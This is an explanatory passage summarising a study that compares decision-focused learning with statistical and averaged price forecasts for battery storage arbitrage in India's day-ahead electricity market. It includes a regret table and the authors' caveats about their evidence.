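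One test used the Indian day-ahead market, where prices have been capped at 10,000 rupees per MWh since April 2023. In the first year of forecasts, an SPO+ model with a short training run forecast prices about 2,450 rupees too high on average. Most of this error came from the short training, since it fell to about 430 rupees with 33 times as many steps. Taking the price level from an ordinary regression removed most of the harm.

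The main test covered 1,158 days from July 2023 to August 2026 and used a battery that runs for four hours at full power. Mukherjee and Panda compared five models trained on decisions with three statistical forecasts and the plain average of those three. The statistical forecasts came from a regression, gradient boosting and a LASSO (a regression that drops inputs of little use).

| Method | Regret (thousand rupees per MW per year) |
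|---|---|
| Average of the three statistical forecasts | 243 |
| LASSO | 271 |
| Neural network trained on decisions | 290 |
| Gradient boosting | 294 |
| Three linear models trained on decisions | 309 to 314 |
| Regression | 317 |
| Linear model trained with another decision-based loss | 350 |

The average beat the best decision-trained model by about 0.7% of the 6.67 million rupees the battery would have earned with perfect foresight. The gap is small but statistically clear. The linear models trained on SPO+ are the fairest test of the training method, since they use the same inputs as the regression, and they did not reliably beat it. The neural network beat the regression by 9%, but it can fit patterns that a regression can't, so the gain may have little to do with training on decisions.

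The average also had lower regret than the neural network for all eight battery designs tested. But when the cost of battery wear doubled, the neural network moved from third place to second, and its gap to the average fell from 47,000 rupees to 21,000.

Mukherjee and Panda then ran the same models on 53 later days, when 62% of prices were at the cap. The plain regression did best, with a regret of 267,000 rupees a year against 290,000 for the average and 332,000 for the neural network. The network's gap to the average was 42,000, almost the same as in the long test, but the 95% interval ran from −45,000 to +135,000. Less than two months of trading was too short to establish the difference that was clear over three years.

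Other studies have found gains. Smets, Toubeau and colleagues (2025), in *Value-oriented price forecasting for arbitrage strategies of Energy Storage Systems*, trained price forecasts for storage in the Belgian balancing market. They used an adjustable loss function that accounts for how prices vary over time, and chose its settings by profit. Their forecasts led to more profit than those from several other techniques, including a neural network trained for accuracy. The test lasted two months, about as long as the test that could not distinguish most of the Indian models, so some of the advantage could be luck. Mukherjee and Panda also mention a 2026 study of energy storage with strong results for decision-focused learning, and conclude that the method's value depends on the market and on how the forecast is used.

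They have reservations about their own evidence. They had already singled out the average and the LASSO in earlier work on the same Indian data, so the long test is a fairer check on the decision-trained models than on the choice of winner. They also tested only their own versions of decision-focused learning and didn't try to reproduce the published ones.

Decision-focused learning helps most when a model is too simple to be right everywhere, because training on decisions can move its errors to hours in which they cost nothing. A model that already forecasts the mean well has few costly errors left to move, and Mukherjee and Panda cite theoretical work showing that training for accuracy first can work very well in that case. In the Indian market, combining three different forecasts reduced regret by more than any of the decision-based losses did.
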